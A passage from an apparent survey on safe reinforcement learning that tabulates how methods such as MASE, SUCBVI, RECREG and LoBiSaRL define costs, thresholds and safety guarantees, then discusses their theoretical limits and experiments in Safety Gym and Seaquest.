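| MASE | Cost of each action | By step, and by state if the threshold depends on it | No violations, with probability at least $1-\delta$ |
| SUCBVI | Cost of each state | Constant | Bounded total violation |
| pSRL and ER-pSRL | Accident probability from the start | Constant | Every policy within the limit, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ |
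| RECREG with a learned model | Tail risk under the backup policy | By step | Only after enough visits to every state-action pair |
| LoBiSaRL | Chance of any unsafe action from now on | Constant | Safe for the rest of the run, with high probability |

MASE is the most flexible because it compares each action only with the threshold it has just observed, so its safety guarantee covers thresholds that depend on both state and step. Its regret bound covers fewer cases because it assumes that future reward depends only on the state, the action and the step. If the threshold is a remaining budget, that budget would have to be part of the state for the bound to apply.

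A designer could adapt SUCBVI to limits that vary by state by subtracting each state's limit from its cost. For limits that vary by step, the designer would need to include the step number in the state. With 100 steps per episode, this would multiply the number of states $S$ by 100, and therefore the $\sqrt{SN}$ violation bound by ten.

MASE and RECREG have both been tested on larger tasks, but in versions that their main theorems do not cover. In Safety Gym, MASE used a deep Gaussian process, whereas its theorem is for an ordinary one. Goodall and Belardinelli ran RECREG with a neural network model of the environment on the video game Seaquest and on Safety Gym with camera images, so the safety guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. In Seaquest, RECREG earned more reward than two related methods and had a low violation rate. But one of the two sets of safety rules used there was so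 close to good play that an agent without a safety constraint also rarely broke it.
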